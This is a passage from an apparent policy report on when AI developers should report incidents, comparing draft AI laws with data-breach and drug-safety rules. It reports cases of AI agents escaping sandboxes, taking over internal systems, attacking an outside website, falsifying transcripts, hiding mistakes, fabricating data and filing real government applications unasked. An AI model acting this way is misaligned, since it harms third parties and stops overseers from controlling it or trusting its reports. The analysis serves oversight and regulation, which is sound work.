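In the April test of Mythos, the plan would have covered the escape the researcher requested but not the model's further route to the internet. Anthropic built its weakened sandbox to elicit out-of-bounds behaviour, so that behaviour would be exempt under a rule like California's. It might not be exempt under the June draft in Congress, which withdraws the exemption when a result indicates similar behaviour in deployment. Leaving the sandbox in 39% of scenarios is some indication that a model would behave similarly in deployment.

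The exemption also makes no difference to events that a law doesn't cover. Anthropic's model invented a witness account for the Philadelphia police, but SB 53 covers only a model's deception of its own developer, so the incident would not be reportable even outside a test.

### What OpenAI and California did next

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks. On August 21 OpenAI, which had opposed California's first attempt at an AI safety law, asked the state to strengthen SB 53 so that it would cover models during training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the proposed trigger was conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

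The word "could" would allow a report before anyone suffers harm. But both parts of the definition concern third parties, so an agent that took over only OpenAI's own systems, as agents did in June, would not clearly meet it.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more cases from training and evaluation over the previous six months. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first disclosed under a new framework. Some involved models that hid mistakes or made up data, according to *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026). A model that hides its mistakes from its developer is a clearer case of deception than the agent in Example B, but California's law would still require evidence of increased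 catastrophic risk.

That month Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. A governor's order can direct state agencies but can't add events to the list in SB 53.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered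 subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

These are allegations, and a count of 80 doesn't show how serious the incidents were. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has found (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release tests.

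The state brought its claims under public nuisance and unfair competition law, so it doesn't have to show that SB 53 required a report. But it had to open an investigation and issue subpoenas to learn about incidents that a broader duty might have required OpenAI to report at the time. If the alleged admission is accurate, OpenAI could count its losses of control when an authority demanded a count, which suggests that a duty to keep one would be practical.

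### Anthropic's visa applications

The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October are a useful comparison because they involved no break-in. The model used the real form when its practice copy failed to load, filing one application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The State Department had not processed any of the applications when Anthropic discovered them. Anthropic itself reported them to the government.

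Most of the triage questions have worrying answers in this case. Nobody told the model to use the real site, the applications reached a government system, the behaviour recurred, and Anthropic had not designed the test to elicit it. However, the public accounts do not describe any attempt to conceal the behaviour, and concealment is the only feature that could have made the case reportable in California without an injury.

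The applications were probably harmless, but they showed that a model could act on a live government system for months before its developer noticed. The false police tip revealed the same weakness in monitoring. Philadelphia police, who had flagged the tip as spam and not investigated it, called the two-month delay "unacceptable". In the same report, Anthropic described models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data. The company has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

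Hoefer thinks the visa case looks much like a control incident under the federal guidance, which counts such incidents whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance is voluntary, but its definition fits odd transcripts better than California's because it depends on what the agent did and which controls it breached.

### When each rule would have required a report

The table applies each rule as if it had been in force throughout 2026. For Hugging Face, it starts from the dates when OpenAI's staff noticed something. For the visa applications, the earliest possible date is when Anthropic discovered them.

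| Rule | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No report on the state's reading; otherwise due August 4 at the earliest | No report |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably no report; otherwise due July 23 at the earliest | No report |
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Arguably from July 20, when OpenAI suspected its models | No report |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June draft | Late May | Arguable, on discovery |
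| FRONTIER Act, July version | July 5, or late May on a broad reading | Arguable, on discovery |
| OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 | July 20 | No report |
| White House demand | July 20 at the latest | Probably on discovery |

California's deadline is 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Even if the deception clause applied, the state could have received the report two weeks after OpenAI told the public. New York's 72-hour deadline would also have fallen after the public disclosure. Both deadlines could be even later if OpenAI learned of the falsified transcripts only during the outside investigation.

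The EU date is uncertain for a different reason. Constantin points out that Europe's rules may not cover the model that did most of the work, because OpenAI used it only internally. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, also took part, so OpenAI may have had to report that model's role.

The June draft gives the earliest date because it covers behaviour that suggests a model is trying to gain unauthorized access. The internal team saw that behaviour in May during training runs, which the draft's exemption for tests would not cover. Under FRONTIER, the date depends on when OpenAI "lost control". By July 5, OpenAI knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system, which is hard to describe as anything but a loss of control. On a stricter reading, OpenAI lost control earlier, when agents first reached the internet.

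A report in late May would have given officials about six weeks before the attack, and one on July 5 would have given them six days. Six days could be enough to ask OpenAI whether it was safe to resume the evaluations, but only if an official read the report at once.

### Counting repeated minor signals

Another kind of rule would require a report when minor signals accumulate, even if none would qualify alone. For example, a developer might have to file a report if its staff notice three incidents within 90 days in which an agent crossed a boundary without being told to. Each incident would count from the day someone noticed it.

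OpenAI's staff noticed such incidents in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, so the rule would have required a report on July 5. If the rule had needed only two incidents, it would have required a report on June 27, two weeks before the attack.

A counting rule works only if the developer counts incidents together. The people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so they and the people who did know might each have counted one incident and reported nothing. The rule would need a single register that security staff, safety researchers and the people who run evaluations must all use. The register would be useful even if it never led to a report, because anyone who opened it on July 5 would have seen the two earlier entries.

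The visa applications are harder to count because they all came from the same fault, so twenty of them are not twenty independent pieces of evidence that the model is dangerous. A rule could count them as one incident and still require a report because the fault continued for months. Without better monitoring, though, the rule would have required a report only when Anthropic found the applications, not in August. That is more than California's law required.

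The number of reports would depend on what counts as minor. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If OpenAI did lose control more than 80 times, one report for every three incidents would mean about 27 reports, which a small office could read. There could be thousands if every unrequested search for a password also counted.

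The developer should therefore record Example B in the register but not report it yet. It should report the example if similar searches bring the count to three, or immediately if the login records show that the agent found a credential and used it without permission.

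## Judging suspected access to model weights

In Example C, a contractor's account was active for 40 minutes on a server that holds model weights, and the logs of outbound traffic from that period are missing. The developer can't rerun the session as it could a capability test, and it has no transcript to read. Hospitals, banks and shops have faced the same problem for decades when they learn that an intruder got into a computer but can't show whether the intruder copied anything. Data-breach laws specify when they must notify someone despite that uncertainty.

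### Access or acquisition

Every US state requires companies to notify people about breaches of their personal data, but states differ on what an intruder must have done to trigger notice. California, which passed the first such law in 2002, requires notice when an unauthorized person has acquired the data, or when the company reasonably believes so. Florida requires only unauthorized access. If an intruder spends an hour in a customer database and leaves no sign of copying it, that is a breach in Florida, while in California the company must decide whether it is reasonable to believe the intruder took data. New York's law originally required acquisition, but in 2019 the state added access, which is usually easier to establish.

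An access trigger also covers many intrusions that harm nobody, so many states excuse a company from notifying people if it finds that harm is unlikely. In Florida, the company must first investigate and consult law enforcement, then send the state its written reasons within 30 days, so officials learn of the breach even when customers don't. This exemption would make less difference for AI, where the state is already the main recipient of the report, because a developer that had to send officials its reasons for not reporting would in effect be filing a short report.

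California's data-breach law has no exception for unlikely harm, so a California retailer must notify customers if it reasonably believes someone took their Social Security numbers. Under SB 53, an AI developer that knows someone took its model weights doesn't have to file an incident report until a person is hurt.

### How the US health privacy rule changed

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects American medical records. HHS has tried two tests for uncertain breaches, and HHS (2013) explains why it replaced the first.

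Under the 2009 rule, a hospital had to notify patients only if an improper use or disclosure of their records posed a "significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm". HHS chose this threshold to match existing state laws and because it worried that patients who received notices about trivial events would become anxious and eventually stop paying attention.

About 60 of the roughly 70 public comments on this test supported it. Supporters, including healthcare providers, insurers and some members of Congress, argued that the organization that had the breach knew the facts best. Opponents, mostly consumer groups and other members of Congress, thought the test set the bar for notice too high. Some of them wanted a notice after every improper disclosure. Others wanted hospitals to assess whether the information had been compromised, without predicting whether anyone would suffer.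 Several commenters couldn't tell what the rule required of a hospital that didn't know.

HHS largely sided with the minority. Since 2013, it has presumed that an improper use or disclosure is a breach unless the organization demonstrates a "low probability" that the information has been compromised. Its main reasons were that some organizations may have read the old test as setting a much higher threshold than HHS intended, and that judgments about harm to a patient were too subjective to be consistent.

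The assessment must consider at least four factors:

1. the nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patients;
2. who used the information or received it;
3. whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, or only had the opportunity;
4. how far the organization has reduced the risk.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that an intruder copied a file, and a 10% chance that an intruder who had the file would misuse it. Under the 2009 test, the hospital could multiply the two to get 3% and argue that the risk of harm was not significant. Under the 2013 test, it would have to argue that 30% is a low probability, which would be difficult.

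The organization also has the burden of proof and must keep documents to support its conclusion. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* confirms that the organization can send the notices without doing the assessment.

HHS refused to require a notice every time. In its example, a fax goes to the wrong doctor, who calls to say he has destroyed it. The hospital may then be able to show a low probability of compromise, and a notice would only worry the patient.

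The 2013 rule also has a gap, since it assigns the burden of proof without defining exactly what must be proved. HHS didn't attach a number to "low probability," and Bloomberg Law's *HIPAA Omnibus Rule Reshapes Landscape for Health Care Privacy, Security Compliance* observes that organizations may still struggle to decide whether information has been compromised.

### What happened with ransomware

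Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money for the key. After an attack, a hospital is often in the same position as the developer in Example C, because it knows that someone broke into its systems but has no evidence that they took any data.

For some time people disagreed about whether the presumption applied to ransomware. *When do covered entities need to report ransomware incidents to HHS* (2016) reports that people at a health-privacy conference that March gave different answers when asked whether hospitals had to report attacks that locked up data without any sign of copying. The American Hospital Association (2016) announced in July that HHS had published guidance.

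HHS's *FACT SHEET* on ransomware treats records encrypted in an attack as "acquired", because the attackers have "taken possession or control" of them. A hospital must then presume a breach even if it sees no evidence that the attackers copied anything. It can rebut the presumption with technical evidence, such as the exact type of malware, what it does, whether it tried to send data to the attackers, and whether it spread to other machines. A hospital that has identified a strain that can't send files out has a much stronger rebuttal than one that has merely found no trace of a transfer.

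TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, records the objection that this places an undue burden on organizations whose data has clearly not been compromised. But the burden falls mainly on organizations that can't show that their data wasn't compromised. Others can show it by identifying the malware and reconstructing what it did, though the investigation costs money.

The guidance also covers data that the hospital had already encrypted. If a thief steals a laptop that is switched off and properly encrypted, the hospital doesn't have to notify anyone. If the laptop is running and its user opens a malicious attachment, the disk encryption may not help, because the computer decrypts files automatically for anyone with the user's access. Similarly, a server that runs a model has to decrypt the weights to do so, so a developer can't dismiss an intrusion just because the stored file was encrypted.

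### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also makes notification the default. An organization must notify its data protection authority of a breach "unless the personal data breach is unlikely to result in a risk" to people (quoted in LexBlog, 2025). An organization that can't tell whether an intruder copied its customer records will find it hard to say that a risk is unlikely, so it usually has to notify.

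This low threshold produces many notifications. The law firm DLA Piper, which surveys European authorities every year, counted an average of 443 a day in the year to January 2026, or more than 160,000 in total, up from 363 a day the year before.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to require notification only when a breach is "likely to result in a high risk", and to extend the deadline from 72 hours to 96. Slaughter and May's *What changes does the Digital Omnibus make to the EU GDPR* explains that the aim is to reduce the burden on companies and authorities. The proposal raises the level of risk that requires notification, and it also changes what happens when the risk is uncertain. An organization with missing logs may be unable to show either that a risk is unlikely or that a high risk is likely. Under the present test that uncertainty leads to a notification, but under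 the proposed test it may not.

The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the EU's member governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU reporting portal in favor of national ones. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) also reports. Both articles describe where companies would file, but neither mentions whether the governments accepted the higher threshold.

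Europe's experience with the GDPR is a reason to be cautious about copying its reporting threshold for AI, but the numbers are not directly comparable. The GDPR applies to almost every organization in Europe that handles personal data, whereas a law on frontier model weights would cover perhaps a dozen companies.

### Applying the four factors to Example C

The HIPAA presumption takes effect only after an improper use or disclosure, so it resolves doubts about what an intruder took but not about whether there was an intruder. A rule copied word for word from HIPAA might not apply to Example C if the contractor had permission to use the server, even though a thief could have been using the contractor's password.

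A rule for weights could solve this by tying the presumption to observable events. The presumption would start when the developer can't match a session on a weights server to authorized work, or when a session's records of outgoing data are missing. Example C meets the second condition whoever was using the account, so the developer would have to go through the four factors.

The developer should list the files that the account could open. They may include a complete copy of the company's best model, or only one of many pieces that are useless without the others. A theft hardly matters if the weights belong to an old model that the company has already released for anyone to download. HHS asks whether a stranger could work out which patients a record describes, and the equivalent question here is whether a thief could run the model. The thief probably could if the same server held the software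 needed to run it.

**Who had access.** HHS considers a disclosure less worrying if the recipient has a legal duty to protect the information. A contractor who has signed a confidentiality agreement has such a duty, but this is reassuring only if the contractor was the person who logged in. The developer can check the device and location of the login, look for a work order and ask the contractor. If the contractor was on a plane at the time, the developer should assume that someone else had the password. If the contractor remembers the session and the work order matches, theft is less likely, although the contractor could still have stolen the weights.

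**Whether anyone copied the weights.** HHS gives the example of a stolen laptop that the owner recovers. If a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files, the owner can conclude that the thief could have read them but didn't. The logs are missing in Example C, so the developer needs equally good evidence from another source. Network switches may have counted the data that passed through them, and a cloud provider may have billed for it.

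The capacity of the connection can also help establish how much data could have been taken. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1 terabyte. Sending all of it out in 40 minutes would require about 3.3 gigabits per second. If the hardware limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, at most 30 gigabytes could have left, or 3% of the file. That rules out a full copy in this session, but a thief could take the rest in 33 more sessions of the same length, so the developer should check for earlier gaps. The limit also has to apply to transfers within the company, because otherwise the thief could have moved the file to a less protected machine and sent it out from there.

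Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include limits of this kind. They are mainly meant to give security staff time to stop a theft in progress, but they can also provide the evidence to rebut a presumption after the logs fail.

The fourth factor is containment. The developer can disable the account, change the passwords and disconnect the server. These steps make a second theft less likely but don't affect a copy that has already been taken. HHS lets a hospital rely on a trustworthy recipient's assurance that the records have been destroyed. If the developer knows that the contractor copied the weights by mistake, it may be able to inspect the contractor's machines and get a similar assurance. But it can't rely on a thief's promise to delete the file, and it usually can't find out who the thief is. Containment should therefore rarely reduce the estimate by much when the first three factors point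 to a theft.

If the contractor had a work order and the hardware limit rules out a large transfer, the developer can probably demonstrate a low probability that anyone took the weights. A developer that has only the contractor's word can't demonstrate this and should file a report.

The June draft of the AI Incident Reporting Act in the U.S. House of Representatives covers an attempted theft of model weights if the developer "reasonably assesses" that the attempt had a credible prospect of success. This gives the developer the same kind of discretion that the Department of Health and Human Services took away from hospitals in 2013. A company with missing logs could decide in good faith that an attempt had no real prospect of success, and officials would never see its reasoning.

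### Why missing logs are not reassuring

The statement "We have no evidence that anyone copied the weights" is true both when complete logs show no transfer and when the logs are missing. It is reassuring only in the first case, and Bayes' rule quantifies the difference.

Suppose that one in 500 contractor sessions with an unusual feature, such as an odd hour, involves theft. Suppose also that a thief deletes the logs half the time, leaves logs that show the transfer 45% of the time, and hides the transfer so that the logs look normal 5% of the time. In harmless sessions, the logs either look normal or are missing because of a fault. The table gives the probability of theft for two developers, one with reliable logging and one with poor logging.

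| What the developer finds | Logging fails in 1% of harmless sessions | Logging fails in 25% of harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs with no large transfer | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Missing logs | 9.1% | 0.4% |

At the first developer, a missing log is 50 times as likely in a theft as in a harmless session, so it raises the probability of theft from 0.2% to 9.1%. If the developer treated a missing log as a clean one, its estimate would be too low by a factor of about 900. At the second developer, a missing log still doubles the probability. A missing log would lower the probability of theft only if logs went missing more often in harmless sessions than in thefts, which could happen if thieves left the logs alone to avoid attention.

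The second column also shows a problem with relying on probabilities alone. At a 1% reporting threshold, the developer with reliable logs has to report the gap, but the developer with poor logs does not, because its logs fail so often that one more failure is only weak evidence of theft. Its calculation is correct, but the rule rewards it for bad security. A presumption removes this reward because the second developer still has to demonstrate a low probability of theft, and frequent log failures should not count as a demonstration. A regulator would have to say so explicitly, since the 0.4% figure might otherwise qualify as a "low probability".

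A presumption will therefore sometimes require reports that the expected-cost rule would not, until the developer repairs its logging system.

### Why weights justify a lower threshold than records

Nobody can take back stolen records or stolen model weights, but the victims of a data breach can often make the records less useful. A bank can cancel a card number, and a customer can block new loans in their name. This is harder with records such as medical diagnoses, which a patient can't change. A developer likewise can't change a copy of the weights that somebody else holds.

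*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that laws requiring breach notices reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. It compared US states before and after they passed these laws, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Many victims never complain to the commission, and the study can't fully separate the effect of victims protecting themselves from that of companies improving their security to avoid an embarrassing notice. Still, the estimate suggests a real but modest benefit, even though recipients can act on these notices.

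Suppose thieves may have taken 10,000 patient records from a hospital. If they did, 5% of the patients will each lose $1,000 to fraud, or $500,000 in all. If notices prevent 6% of that loss, they save $30,000, so if they cost $10,000, they are worth sending only when the chance of theft is above 33%. The threshold in the earlier example of stolen weights was 1%. All these figures are invented except the 6%, which is loosely borrowed from the average effect of a law. HHS also has reasons to require notices at lower probabilities than this calculation suggests, since patients may want to know who has read their records even if they won't lose money.

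The size of the possible harm lowers the threshold for reporting suspected access to weights. The fact that nobody can recall stolen weights could raise it, because a report is useful only if officials can still act once a copy is gone. They might trace the transfer and seize the machine that received the copy before the thief passes it on. If the model is good at cyberattacks, they could warn the operators of power grids and hospitals to fix the software flaws it is known to find. Both measures work better in the first few days, which favours reporting before the developer has established that a theft took place.

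### What companies did in known cases

The best-documented intrusion at a frontier developer is not publicly known to have reached the model weights. In July 2024, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but had not got into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

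The executives considered what the hacker took and who the hacker was, which a HIPAA assessment also considers. They may well have been right about both, but nobody outside the company had a chance to check, and a government intelligence agency could have helped judge the hacker's identity. Under a rule with a presumption, OpenAI would have had to document why it thought the hacker had not reached the weights. If its evidence was good, it might not have had to report. A rule limited to weights would also not have covered the stolen discussions, which could have helped a competitor or a foreign government build a similar model.

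In two other cases, outsiders did get weights that a developer had not meant to publish. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating. In January 2024, a model that resembled those of the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old model.

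In both cases the weights turned up in public, so neither developer had to infer a theft from a gap in its logs. A spy or criminal who wanted to use a model would have good reason to keep quiet about having it, so a developer that estimates the base rate of theft from the known cases will probably set it too low. Both cases also differ from an intrusion into a developer's own servers, because the companies had deliberately given the weights to outsiders.

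### Would a presumption flood the regulator?

Logs often fail, mostly for mundane reasons. If every gap in a weights server's logs is presumed to be theft, developers might send so many reports that officials miss the serious one. The same concern led HHS to decide against requiring notice of every improper disclosure, and the European Commission now wants fewer notifications, partly to reduce the workload of the authorities that read them.

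The answer depends on how many gaps a developer can explain without a report. Suppose a developer has 300 gaps a year on its weights servers, and a thief causes one gap in 200, the made-up base rate used earlier. If the developer had to report every gap, an average of 1.5 reports, or 0.5%, would be about a real theft, which is below the 1% threshold. Now suppose that independent network counters rule out a large transfer in 280 of the harmless cases. The developer reports the other 20 gaps, and 7.5% of those reports are about a real theft. Ten such developers would send 200 reports a year, fewer than European data protection authorities receive in half a day.

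The reply fails if a developer has no counters or has unreliable ones. A developer that could explain only 30 of the 300 gaps in its logs would send 270 reports, nearly all of them useless. After the first few dozen, officials could reasonably order it to fix its logs, which would also make its weights safer.

A regulator can reduce the burden further by treating minor cases differently. HHS requires prompt notice of breaches that affect 500 or more people, but lets organizations report smaller ones once a year. An AI regulator could likewise accept a yearly list of gaps on servers that hold old or partial weights, with the evidence for each, and require individual reports only for gaps on servers that hold complete copies of the most capable models.

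## Telling a single alarming case from a pattern

A patient who dies while taking a new drug may have died of the drug, the disease or something unrelated, and a single death rarely shows which. Drug regulators therefore have rules on when a company should report a single case and when it should compare many cases first. AI developers face the same question with Example B, because an agent that searches for a credential without mentioning it might be dangerous or just doing what agents routinely do.

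### What a company must report during a drug trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the sponsor of a drug trial, usually the company developing the drug, to report harmful events that meet three conditions. eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the online text of the rule, defines them:

- **Serious.** The event causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or it may need treatment to prevent one of these.
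- **Unexpected.** The investigator brochure, which describes the drug's known risks, doesn't list the event, or lists only a milder or less specific version of it.
- **Possibly caused by the drug.** There must be a "reasonable possibility" of this, which the rule defines as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship".

The sponsor has 15 days to report such an event, or 7 days if it was fatal or life-threatening.

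Sponsors can't avoid reports by filling the brochure with broad categories. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected because it is more severe. A reaction is also unexpected if the brochure mentions it only as something that similar drugs cause. A serious reaction that the brochure lists becomes reportable again if its rate rises by a clinically important amount.

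The rule also requires a sponsor to report animal or test-tube results that suggest a significant risk to people, even if no patient has been hurt. According to the rule, such a finding would ordinarily lead the sponsor to change the trial, the consent form or the brochure. A capability evaluation like Example A's is similar, since it produces evidence of danger before anyone is harmed. An AI law could require a report whenever a test result leads a developer to change its safeguards, and officials could check whether such a change had been made. The law would need other triggers too, because a developer might delay the change to avoid reporting.

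Drug trials also have something like a test exemption. If a trial counts deaths to find out whether a drug prevents them, the sponsor reports those deaths as the trial's plan describes, not one at a time. But if the evidence suggests that the drug caused a death, for example through anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), the sponsor must report that death at once. The June draft in Congress limits its test exemption in much the same way.

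### When one case is enough

In 2010 the FDA rewrote the rule to explain what counts as evidence that a drug caused an event. A single case is enough if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, as with Stevens–Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. One or more cases may be enough if drugs don't usually cause the event but it is otherwise rare among the patients, as with a torn tendon. If the event is common among the patients even without the drug, the sponsor has to show that it happens more often in people who take the drug than in a comparison group. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011) gives the example of a heart attack in an elderly patient, which would not justify a report by itself.

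To see why the categories differ, suppose 1,000 people take a drug for a year. The expected numbers of cases below are invented.

| Event | Cases expected without the drug | Chance of seeing this many by coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stevens–Johnson syndrome | 0.001 | One or more: 0.1% |
| Torn tendon | 0.1 | One or more: 10%; two or more: 0.5% |
| Heart attack | 20 | 21 or more: 44%; 25 or more: 16% |

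One case of Stevens–Johnson syndrome would be a remarkable coincidence, and so would two torn tendons. Five extra heart attacks would not be.

The probability that the drug is harmless also depends on the base rate, so these percentages alone don't give it. Stevens–Johnson syndrome is such strong evidence because it is rare without drugs and drugs are known to cause it.

### Who decides, and the latest guidance

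FDA issued its current guidance on the rule, *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), in December 2025, replacing a 2012 version. The notice announcing it, FDA (2025), lists the changes from an earlier draft, which include advice for small research programmes and rare diseases and ways to compare groups with less "unblinding". The people running many trials don't know which patients received the drug, so that their hopes can't influence the results. Anyone who compares the groups for safety may have to learn who received it, and this unblinding can damage the trial.

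FDA's draft *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021) advised sponsors to plan these comparisons in advance and to identify the serious events they anticipated in their patients. Anticipated events are those that these patients often suffer with or without the drug, such as heart attacks in old age, whereas expected events are known effects of the drug. An AI developer needs to make the same distinction, because an ordinary equipment fault may cause a gap in the logs, while a habit of searching for credentials is the model's own behavior.

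Regulators disagree about whose suspicion should trigger a report. FDA leaves the decision to the sponsor, which must consider the treating doctor's opinion but can overrule it. Ball explains in *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide* that EU regulators want a report if either the sponsor or the doctor suspects the drug, because they worry that sponsors might miss a signal. For AI, an outside evaluator or the company whose systems an agent entered could take the doctor's role. The European approach seems better suited to AI because developers have reasons to decide that nothing happened, and there are few enough developers for officials to read the extra reports.

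### Too many reports during trials

The 2010 rule was supposed to reduce the number of uninformative reports sent to FDA. To find out whether it had, FDA officials studied reports to the agency's office for cancer and blood diseases. Their paper, *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow and colleagues, 2016), found that the office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 48 a day. The number per drug application rose slightly after the new rule.

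Jarow and colleagues then examined 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 and judged only 22 (14%) informative. According to Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, more than half of the reports described effects already listed as expected. Only 38 met all three conditions, and 16 of those concerned events anticipated in the patients anyway.

With a sample of 160, the true share of informative reports could plausibly be between 9% and 20%. Cancer patients also suffer many serious events unrelated to the drug under study, so other FDA offices may have received a higher share of informative reports. And an "informative" report doesn't necessarily show that the drug was dangerous. If 14% of reports had revealed a real danger, that would have been a high rate by the standard of a 1% reporting threshold.

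Jarow and colleagues blame the useless reports on differences between countries' rules, unclear thresholds for reports based on group comparisons, and fear of liability. That fear persisted even though the rule lets a sponsor deny that a report is an admission that the drug caused harm. Vague wording about causation probably wasn't the main reason, because a sponsor can check whether an effect is expected by reading its own brochure.

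### Too few reports after approval

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on doctors and patients to notice problems, and most problems never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had looked intensively for drug reactions in hospitals or general practices, so its results could be used to calculate the share missing from the official reporting system. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half ran from 82% to 98%. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

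Even a severe drug reaction may go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin condition, in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite an earlier review that found a strong link between under-reporting and what health professionals knew and believed about it.

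Manufacturers have less discretion than doctors. When they learn of a serious and unexpected event involving a drug on sale, they must tell FDA within 15 days, without deciding whether the drug caused it. Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic checked 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to mid-2014 for a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* reports that 9.94% were late, including more than 40,000 that involved a death. Companies filed about 90% of reports on time when no death was involved, and 88% when one was. Reports involving a death were still more likely to be late after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, whether the patient used several drugs at once, and who had reported the event.

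The difference is small, and companies may have spent the extra time checking the details of deaths, although the rule doesn't allow for that. The study also couldn't include reports that companies never sent. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) notes that a company can avoid the deadline by calling an event less than serious or by misstating when it first heard of the event. The FDA has sent companies warning letters about both practices.

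The researchers suggested that patients and doctors report directly to the FDA. An AI authority could likewise accept reports from outside evaluators, customers and companies that AI agents have attacked. It could then check whether the developer had reported the same events.

### How regulators find patterns in weak reports

Reports of reactions to drugs on sale come without a comparison group. Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, and most reactions are missing from their database. Regulators can still check whether one kind of reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug.

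The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. It is the share of a drug's reports that concern a given reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs. Suppose a regulator is worried that drug X causes liver failure and finds these reports in its database (the numbers are made up):

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 300 | 59,700 | 60,000 |

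Liver failure accounts for 12 of the 400 reports about drug X (3%) and 300 of the 60,000 reports about other drugs (0.5%). The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3% / 0.5% = 6.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, counted a result as a signal if it had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if liver failure made up the same share of reports for every drug. It is about 48 in this example, so drug X easily qualifies.

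*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives a different cut-off. The lower end of the PRR's 95% confidence interval must be above 1, and there must be at least three reports, or five in a stricter version. Drug X's interval runs from 3.4 to 10.6, so it passes this test too.

The PRR can work even when most reactions go unreported. If doctors fail to report 94% of every kind of reaction to every drug, all the counts in the table shrink by the same proportion and the ratio doesn't change. The ratio becomes misleading when doctors are more likely to report some reactions than others. Suppose a newspaper links drug X to liver failure, and doctors send in 12 more cases that they would not otherwise have reported. The PRR rises from 6 to almost 12, though the drug is no more dangerous.

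The ratio can also hide a danger. If drug X also caused a harmless rash and doctors sent in 800 reports of it, liver failure's share would fall to 12 of 1,200 reports and the PRR would fall to 2, even though just as many patients had liver failure.

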